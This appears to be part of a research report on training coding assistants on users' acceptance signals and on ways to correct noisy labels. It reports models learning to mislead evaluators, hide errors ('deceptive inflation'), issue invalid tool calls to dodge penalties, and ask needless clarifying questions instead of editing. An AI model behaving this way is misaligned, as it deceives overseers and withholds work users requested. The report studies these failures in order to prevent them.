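With Cursor's reward, we can calculate how inattention would affect training. Suppose, as in the previous section, that programmers accept a wrong suggestion 10% of the time if they examine it and 70% of the time if they don't. If they examine a fraction *e* of wrong suggestions, they accept a fraction 0.1*e* + 0.7(1 − *e*). Subtracting 0.25 gives an expected reward of 0.45 − 0.6*e*, which is positive whenever *e* is below 0.75. So even if programmers examine 70% of these suggestions, the model learns to show wrong code rather than nothing.

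The same programmers accept a right suggestion 90% of the time if they examine it and 70% if they don't:

| Examination rate | Reward for right code | Reward for wrong code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

As long as programmers examine some suggestions, correct code receives more reward than wrong code. If the model can produce either in the same situation, training will still favour the correct code, but more slowly when fewer suggestions are examined. The damage occurs when the model can't produce correct code. It should then suggest nothing, but guessing is rewarded more if programmers examine fewer than 75% of suggestions.

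This result depends on the assumption that programmers accept 70% of the suggestions they don't examine. If they accepted fewer than a quarter of them, wrong code could never earn a positive reward under this rule, but the model might learn to withhold good code. Suppose programmers accept only 10% of unexamined suggestions because they usually just keep typing. Right code then earns 0.8*e* − 0.15, which is negative if they examine fewer than about 19% of suggestions.

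### When wrong code beats right code

This report has so far assumed that programmers who don't examine a suggestion are equally likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong. But they may still notice whether the code looks familiar.

Suppose a program has to compare a secret token sent by a visitor with the one on file. The conventional way to compare two pieces of text in Python is `==`, but the time this takes can reveal how much of a guess was correct, which may help an attacker. The safer choice is a less familiar function, `hmac.compare_digest`. Say that programmers who examine these suggestions accept the right but unusual one 90% of the time and the wrong but conventional one 10% of the time. Those who don't examine them accept the unusual one 40% of the time and the conventional one 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

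| Examination rate | Right but unusual code accepted | Wrong but conventional code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.385 | 59% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 74% |
| 0 | 40% | 90% |

Below an examination rate of about 0.385, the wrong suggestion earns the higher reward. At a rate of 0.2, both rewards are still positive, but the probabilities of the model's possible outputs in a given situation add up to 1, so training on this feedback makes the conventional, wrong code more likely and the safe code less likely.

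The crossing point depends on two gaps in acceptance rates. Let *d* be how much more often programmers accept the right suggestion when they examine both (0.8 here), and *b* how much more often they accept the wrong one when they examine neither (0.5). Programmers accept the wrong suggestion more often overall if *e*, the share of suggestions they examine, is below *b* / (*b* + *d*), which is 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.385. If *b* is 0.1, this happens only when they examine fewer than 11% of suggestions, and if *b* is zero, it never happens.

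The formula assumes that programmers examine both suggestions equally often. If a familiar look discourages them from checking, they can accept the wrong suggestion more often than the right one even at a much higher average rate of examination. For example, if half of all suggestions were unusual, programmers who examined only those would check half of what they saw. If they accepted every conventional suggestion unread, they would still accept 90% of the right but unusual code and 100% of the wrong but conventional code.

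Inattention therefore adds random error to the log if it is unrelated to the content, and systematic error if it favours plausible-looking code. A company can overcome random error by collecting more data. With the numbers in the first example, telling right code from wrong with the same statistical confidence takes roughly nine times as many suggestions at an examination rate of 0.5 as at 1, and about 240 times as many at 0.1. A company that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day might be able to collect that many. But if systematic error is large enough to rank wrong code above right code, more data only increases the statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

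In practice, inattention probably adds both random and systematic error. A programmer who presses Tab while distracted adds mostly random error. Barke's participants, who looked for a familiar shape in the code, would add systematic error whenever a wrong suggestion had the right shape. To estimate *b*, a company would have to show programmers right and wrong versions of the same code, some conventional and some unusual, and record which ones they accepted without checking.

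### Training on an incomplete check

Some experimental evidence suggests that training on a weak check produces code whose errors people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the developers usually train a second model to imitate those judgements and supply the reward.

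Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of code to train such a model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with the evaluators' later judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

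They trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model this way. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

After the training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were not correct more often. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 47.9% of the wrong programs after training, up from 29.6% before.

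The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong programs from after the training often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas those from before it typically failed the first. The later wrong programs also had fewer separate functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. In one case, a program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, while its successor passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

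The reward had a systematic error. It did not penalize any fault that two easy tests couldn't reveal, and the model improved only on what those tests covered. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs that passed all the tests, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often.

The experiment studied people who check too little rather than people who don't check at all, and the training reward came from tests rather than from the evaluators. It therefore applies to acceptance logs only by analogy. The evidence is also thin because there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more mistakes after the training, and the average increase barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

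The study's training setup also had problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that on the study's other task, answering questions about a story, the model had usually seen too little of the story to answer. They reran one version with the full text, a newer model and a few other changes. In that version, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

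In the programming experiment, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became hard to read. The programming experiment and the human evaluations were not rerun, so the size of this effect is unknown. The model rewarded for passing all the tests did not become as misleading, though it presumably worked under the same limits, which suggests that the limits aren't the whole explanation.

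Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create a reason to mislead. They also distinguish paid annotators' feedback, which the study was about, from users' feedback, which includes acceptances, and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the result

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an evaluator who sees only part of what a model did, forms a belief about the rest, and gives feedback based on that belief. If the training algorithm assumes the evaluator saw everything, the model learns to maximise how good the result looks to the evaluator instead of how good it actually is.

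One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The same problem can arise when an assistant writes code. In an example with invented values, a function that works is worth 10 to the programmer, one that fails with a visible error is worth −2, and one that fails silently is worth −10, because someone will find the fault much later. The programmer sees only whether an error appears. If none does, the programmer believes there is a 20% chance of a silent failure, and so expects the function to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

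When the model can't make the function work, it earns 6 points for hiding the error and −2 for showing it, even though hiding it is actually 8 points worse. Showing the error would earn more only if the programmer thought the chance of a silent failure was above 60%, and few people are that suspicious of code that seems to run.

Lang and colleagues define two ways the training can go wrong. In "deceptive inflation", the model makes evaluators overestimate its work more than the best possible model would, for example by hiding an error, and earns a higher apparent reward for it. In "overjustification", the model reduces how much evaluators underestimate its work, but makes the result worse overall in doing so. For example, an agent might fill the screen with log messages nobody wants to prove that it completed every step.

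They then prove that a model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best model, if two conditions hold. What happened must fully determine what the evaluator sees, and training must produce a model that is best by the evaluator's judgement but not in fact. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model with unlimited feedback, so it shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but not how far a real product will go.

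A programmer who accepts a 40-line suggestion after reading the first five lines is much like this evaluator, since the other 35 lines are effectively hidden. The comparison isn't exact, because evaluators in the theory choose between two results and weigh their beliefs sensibly, and a programmer pressing Tab may do neither.

The theory also supports the distinction between random and systematic error. Lang and colleagues show that evaluators' choices can still contain enough information to recover what they want if their observations are noisy but don't consistently hide anything, and they reason correctly about the noise. But if two outcomes always look the same to the evaluators, their choices may never reveal which one they prefer. In the example above, the algorithm could not learn from any number of clean screens that silent failures are worse than visible ones.

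### Training an agent on users' reactions

Cursor has extended its method from inline suggestions to Composer, a model that works as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model, checks it for significant regressions on a set of standard tests, and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

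In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Persistence is a stricter measure than a click on Keep, because a programmer who soon finds a fault will remove the code. But a faulty edit also persists if nobody finds the fault, and users have no reason to complain about a fault they haven't noticed. The shorter wait could also have reduced complaints by itself. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, margins of error or measure of correctness, so it is hard to judge how much the changes matter.

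Cursor describes two ways in which Composer's training went wrong. One involved tool calls, which are fixed-format instructions that Composer issues to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. If Composer failed a certain kind of task nine times out of ten, attempting it would bring a penalty on average, while an invalid call would avoid the penalty by removing the example from the training data. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

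The other problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases, the model found a way to avoid the penalty for failure, much as the Tab model does by staying silent. Programmers often want inline completion to stay silent, but a broken call or a needless question doesn't help a user who has asked an agent to fix a bug.

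### Are users less forgiving than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argue that the exploits are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, gets a higher score. Users trying to get work done are "less forgiving", and each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward accurately measures what users want.

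This argument is good for faults that users notice. Someone who wants a bug fixed will quickly get annoyed by an agent that keeps asking questions, whereas a badly designed benchmark might not penalise the questions. But the argument is much weaker for faults that users don't notice.

Suppose users keep 95% of correct edits. They also keep 95% of faulty edits if they don't notice the fault, but only 10% if they do. For a fault users notice 20% of the time, they keep 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 95% = 78% of the edits. The 17-point gap is a clear training signal against the fault. For a fault they notice only 2% of the time, they keep 93.3%, and the gap shrinks to 1.7 points. If users are 3 points more likely to keep the faulty version because it is shorter or tidier, training will favour the fault.

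Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it has already been rewarded for an edit whose fault appears a week later. Security flaws are a likely example. Participants in Perry's study rated the insecure code they had written with an assistant as fairly secure, and would presumably have kept it.

A benchmark can detect faults like these more reliably than user acceptances can. A test that sends malicious input to a program will expose a flaw every time, however tidy the code looks. Cursor runs tests before each release, which could catch a model that had become much worse. A small decline in each five-hour cycle would be harder to detect, unless the company also compared new versions with much older ones.

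Jackson and colleagues expect future feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because agents will work on longer tasks and users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A complete result makes it easier to see whether a feature works at all, but it also contains more code to check. A user who tries the new feature, likes it and moves on has approved hundreds of lines of code based on a few clicks.

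## Correcting the signal before training

Besides getting programmers to check more suggestions, a company can correct its acceptance log before training on it. It can drop some acceptances or give them less weight, or it can use a training method designed to handle wrong labels. All of these corrections need information that a plain log of key presses doesn't contain, and their accuracy depends on the accuracy of that information.

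### Counting only code that survives

A survival label counts an acceptance as approval only if the code is still there, unchanged or nearly so, after a set time. Examples are the ten-minute measure that Mozannar and colleagues recommended in 2022 and Cursor's persistence measure for Composer's edits.

In GitHub's 2022 survey, the rate at which accepted suggestions survived for ten minutes did not correlate with how productive people felt. This is a weak argument against using survival for training, because people can feel productive while accepting faulty code.

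A survival label could change the log a lot. In *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (2025), Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues observed ten developers, who often changed their minds about whether to trust a suggestion and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the finding suggests that many first decisions are provisional.

Using survival as the label improves the signal only if programmers remove or rewrite a larger share of the wrong suggestions than of the right ones. In the earlier example, programmers who examined half of 100 suggestions accepted 64, of which 48 were right and 16 wrong. Suppose that within ten minutes they remove half of the wrong ones and rewrite an eighth of the right ones for unrelated reasons. That leaves 42 right and 8 wrong, so the share that is right rises from 75% to 84%. If they notice none of the faults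 but still rewrite the same amount of right code, 42 right and 16 wrong remain, and the share falls to 72%.

The main flaw, as with Composer's edits, is that code nobody examined also survives, so most of the remaining errors are ones that people overlook.

Developers may also remove or rewrite correct code for reasons unrelated to its quality. Wu and colleagues found that developers often treated suggestions as drafts, using the assistant to get a first version into the project and then refining the design. A draft can be useful even if none of it remains an hour later. A company could ignore small edits so that renaming a variable doesn't count as a rejection, but it would then also miss small bug fixes, such as changing `count--` to `count++`.

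A longer wait gives people more time to find faults, but it also gives them more time to change good code, and it delays training. For Cursor's Tab model, a label that took a week to arrive would describe a version the company had long since replaced.

### Giving a bare acceptance less weight

Discounting keeps every acceptance but gives it a smaller reward than stronger evidence of success. Iscan (2026), in *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents*, describes a memory that stores past fixes and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new error. An acceptance there means that someone took up a retrieved fix, rather than a suggestion in an editor, but it is similarly weak evidence. These are the default rewards:

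| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Someone verifies the fix | 1.00 |
| Someone accepts the retrieved fix | 0.35 |
| Someone rejects it | −0.60 |
| The retrieved fix proves to be a false match | −1.00 |

Verification often comes much later than retrieval, so the system has to connect the two. If the record of the verified fix names the original retrieval, the reward counts in full. If the system has to infer the connection from recent activity, it multiplies the reward by 0.75.

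Iscan explains that a fixed scale keeps learning stable. This supports limiting rewards to between −1 and 1, but it doesn't support any particular value within that range, so it doesn't justify a ratio of 0.35 to 1.00. The evaluation doesn't justify the ratio either. The learned part of the system ran only in the background, and the full system made the expected decision in 80% of 200 test cases, the same rate as the version without the learned part.

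The reward for an acceptance could be justified by the chance that the accepted code is right. If right code is worth 1 and wrong code −1, an acceptance that is right with probability *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. A reward of 0.35 then corresponds to acceptances that are right 67.5% of the time. In the running example, the appropriate reward would be 0.86 if programmers examined everything, 0.50 if they examined half and 0.20 if they examined nothing. If wrong code did three times as much harm as right code did good, an acceptance with a 75% chance of being right would be worth 0. The ratio therefore depends on an error rate and a judgement about the harm of wrong code relative to the benefit of right code, neither of which is in the log.

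Discounting can still make a model more cautious. If Cursor multiplied its illustrative reward for an acceptance by 0.35 and left the penalty for a rejection unchanged, showing a suggestion would earn a positive reward on average only if its chance of acceptance was above about 49%, up from 25%. With the acceptance rates used earlier, wrong code would earn a positive average reward only if programmers examined fewer than 35% of suggestions, down from 75%. But if programmers usually ignore the suggestions they don't examine, the same discount would teach the model to withhold correct code whenever they examined fewer than about 48% of suggestions, up from 19%.

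A uniform discount also leaves the order of suggestions unchanged. If programmers accept a familiar but wrong suggestion more often than an unusual but right one, multiplying both rewards by 0.35 still leaves the wrong one ranked higher. Verified fixes could reverse the ranking, but only if people verify enough code of that kind and their checks reveal the fault.

### Estimating whether anyone looked

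Search engines face a similar problem, because people rarely click on results they never look at, and they look mostly at the top of the page. Thorsten Joachims and other researchers developed a correction that gives a click more weight if the result appeared where people seldom look. Let *p* be the chance that a user looks at the result's position, and let *c* be 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. Over *n* displays, the estimated chance that a user who looks at the result will click on it is

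(1/*n*) × Σ (*c* / *p*)

Suppose people look at the top result 90% of the time and the fifth result 30% of the time. Each is shown 100 times, and the top result gets 45 clicks while the fifth gets 24. The estimated share of people who click a result after looking at it is 45 / 90 = 50% for the top result and 24 / 30 = 80% for the fifth, so the fifth is better even though it gets fewer clicks.

The search engine can estimate how often people look at each position by shuffling results at random. If the same result gets 60 clicks per 100 displays at the top and 20 in fifth place, people must look at fifth place a third as often as the top.

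Inline completion shows one suggestion at the cursor, so the log has no differences in position from which to estimate attention. A company could randomise something else, but that variable would have to affect whether programmers look at a suggestion without otherwise affecting whether they accept it. Delay, for example, wouldn't qualify, because a slow suggestion may arrive too late to be useful.

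Iscan uses the same kind of weighting to estimate how well a different way of choosing fixes would have worked. This requires variation in which candidate appears first, but the live system always puts its highest-scoring candidate there. The log therefore contains no responses to the other candidates in first place, and weighting can't make up for the missing data.

The search formula also assumes that people don't click without looking, whereas programmers can press Tab without reading. In the running example, dividing the acceptance rate of 64% by the examination rate of 0.5 gives an impossible 128%. The company has to subtract the unexamined acceptances first:

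P(accept if examined) = [P(accept) − (1 − *e*) × P(accept if not examined)] / *e*

This gives (0.64 − 0.5 × 0.7) / 0.5, or 58%, which is correct. But the company would need to know both the examination rate and how often programmers accept suggestions they don't examine, and small errors in these figures can change the result a lot when programmers examine few suggestions. At an examination rate of 0.1, programmers in the example accept 68.8% of suggestions. A company that put the acceptance rate for unexamined suggestions at 68% instead of 70% would get 76% instead of 58%.

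Using the log to predict what the programmer is doing might help. Mozannar and colleagues trained small models to do this on their labelled recordings, but concluded that they had too little labelled data for high accuracy. They suggest labelling more sessions, using methods that also learn from unlabelled logs, or adding screen recordings that show cursor movement. Many programmers would presumably object to having their screens recorded at work. Better predictions also wouldn't identify when programmers accept code with no intention of checking it, because there is no label for that.

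### Judging code from the user's next message

People who use a chat panel or an agent often reveal in their next message what they thought of the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, turned such messages into training labels. The team collected conversations that senior software engineers at its own company had with a coding assistant during everyday work. It removed the assistant's reasoning and most of its tool output, then had a language model, Qwen-Plus, label each user message.

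The judge records, among other things:

- **Polarity**, which is whether the user expressed a positive, negative or neutral view of the assistant's previous answer.
- **Confidence**, which is how clear the user's view is from the message.
- **Fairness**, which is whether that view matches what the assistant actually did.

The judge must cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" counts as neutral, because the user has moved on without commenting on the result. If a user runs the assistant's code and pastes in the error message, that counts as negative even if the user doesn't complain.

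The fairness field is the most relevant to unexamined acceptances. In one example from the judge's instructions, the assistant writes a function that calls itself and never stops, and the user looks only at its first line and says that it looks fine. The judge should label this feedback positive but unreasonable, and the instructions warn against using such a case as a positive example.

The dataset covers 125,528 conversations and 535,737 labelled rounds, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's response. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. An acceptance log would probably have recorded approvals in many of the neutral rounds, since the users carried on working. Labelling these rounds neutral rather than positive is a major improvement, and the complaints also contain more detail than a rejection does. Of the negative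 messages, 56.6% concerned faulty implementation and 21.1% a misunderstanding of the request.

The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate every answer equally. A weighted version multiplies each answer's influence by 1.2 if the user's reaction was positive, 1.0 if neutral and 0.8 if negative. The third method, Span-KTO, makes well-received answers more likely and badly received ones less likely, and teaches the model to imitate the neutral ones.

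Span-KTO did best on all five of the team's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repair tasks, it solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On an internal benchmark, the share rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. These repair benchmarks' tests don't depend on user satisfaction, so the results are good evidence that the labels contain useful information about code. They don't show how the labels compare with acceptances, because the team didn't train a model on acceptances.

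The weighted version is a warning about choosing discounts by intuition. These are average scores on three sets of repair tasks for different weights on badly received answers:

| Weight | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no discount) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |

A company that gave rejected answers a weight of 0.5 because it sounded reasonable would have done much worse than one that ignored the labels. The Qwen Team explains that even rejected answers contain material worth learning from. It's less clear why halving their weight was worse than discarding them, and some of that difference may be chance.

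If a user doesn't notice a fault in an answer and asks for the next feature, the judge should label the reaction neutral, so Span-KTO still trains the model to imitate the faulty answer. The fairness label could catch some of these cases, but the training formulas use only polarity.

The judge may also miss the same faults as the user. It rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable, but it worked from the conversation with most of the tool output removed. As further evidence of reliability, the team reports that 60.8% of rounds were negative in failed conversations, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge decided which conversations had failed, so the comparison is not an independent check. Finally, senior engineers at the company that develops the model may complain more precisely than most users.

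### Checking a sample independently

A company can estimate how often accepted code is wrong by having someone other than the person who accepted it check a random sample. If experts review 400 accepted suggestions and find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. That margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 400 reviews are as informative for a log of a billion acceptances as for one of a million. At ten minutes each, the 400 reviews would take about 67 hours.

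The bigger uncertainty is how many faults the experts miss. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites Michael Fagan's 1976 finding that formal inspections, with trained moderators and assigned roles, found up to 80% of errors in some cases. If the experts found 80% of the wrong suggestions and raised no false alarms, the true error rate would be about 19%. If they found only half, it would be 30%. Under the simple scheme above, an acceptance should earn a reward of about 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Planting known faults in the sample would give a rough estimate of how many the experts miss.

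Reviewers also need to know what the code is for. Kamalı and colleagues say reviewers' main challenge is understanding why a change was made, and an outsider looking at one accepted line would know even less about that than a colleague reviewing a pull request. Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not solve the problem, since Kamalı and colleagues also cite research in which assisted reviewers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

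Automated tests are cheaper than human reviewers and aren't affected by fatigue, but they need a complete program and a clear statement of what it should do. Even then, the tests can be wrong. In tasks taken from real projects, the Qwen Team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the request and others that passed only if the output contained a spelling mistake.

An AI agent could write and run new tests for each sample. When the team tried this on whole programs, the agent often read the code without running it and passed programs that looked plausible but were wrong. With the best version of its instructions, the agent's choice among up to four programs matched the one that did best on the original tests 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%.

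An audit can also reveal systematic error, if the sample includes enough code of the relevant kind. In the earlier example of comparing secret tokens, security experts would recognise that `==` was the wrong choice however many programmers had accepted it. The company could then lower the reward for that pattern, or train directly on the experts' judgements. A random sample of 400 might contain no such comparisons, so the company would have to select extra cases where it suspects a problem. It should also audit some of the suggestions that programmers didn't accept, to find out how much good code the model is learning not to suggest.

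### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how badly the model's output fits the labels. Noise-robust losses are designed to limit the damage from wrong labels. One approach corrects for known error rates. Let *R* be the rate at which programmers accept right code and *W* the rate at which they accept wrong code. Each suggestion then gets the score

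(*y* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

where *y* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a suggestion passed over. At an examination rate of 0.5 in the running example, *R* is 0.8 and *W* is 0.4, so an acceptance scores 1.5 and a pass scores −1. Right code scores 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 on average, and wrong code scores 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. The individual labels are still unreliable, but their average is now correct.

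This works less well when few people check. At an examination rate of 0.1, *R* is 0.72 and *W* is 0.64, so an acceptance scores 4.5 and a pass scores −8. The averages are still 1 and 0, but the individual scores vary so widely that the company needs far more data.

The correction also assumes one acceptance rate for all right suggestions and another for all wrong ones. In the token example, programmers who examined a fifth of suggestions accepted the safe but unusual code 50% of the time and the unsafe but conventional code 74% of the time. Scoring both with the overall rates of 0.8 and 0.4 gives the safe code an average of 0.25 and the unsafe code 0.85, so the unsafe code still scores higher. To fix this, the company would need an audit to estimate separate acceptance rates for conventional and unusual code.

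Another approach limits how much any single example can affect training. The standard loss for a language model grows without limit as the model assigns a lower probability to the labelled answer, so a few absurd labels can have a large influence. A loss with a ceiling reduces that influence. Span-KTO's loss for positive and negative answers has a ceiling, although the team adopted the method to push the model away from bad answers. A ceiling helps if the wrong labels are rare and scattered. If most programmers accept the same plausible mistake, the correct labels are the rare ones, and the ceiling limits their influence instead.

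### How the corrections compare

| Correction | What it needs | What it can improve | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival labels | Tracking of accepted code over time | Removes faults that people notice soon after accepting | Unnoticed faults survive, and useful drafts don't |
| Discounting | An error rate and a judgement about costs | Makes a model less eager to guess | Leaves a wrong ranking of suggestions unchanged |
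| Examination models | The chance that someone checked, and the acceptance rate without a check | Separates lack of attention from poor quality | Inline completion has no positions to vary, and small errors in the estimates grow |
| Judgements from replies | Conversations and a reliable judge | Stops treating silence as approval and records why users object | The user and the judge may miss the same fault |
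| Audit samples | Experts or trustworthy tests | Estimates the error rate and can reveal plausible mistakes | Reviewers miss faults and lack context, and rare problems need targeted samples |
| Noise-robust losses | Error rates, or wrong labels that are scattered | Reduces the effect of random mistakes | Can reinforce a mistake that most programmers accept |
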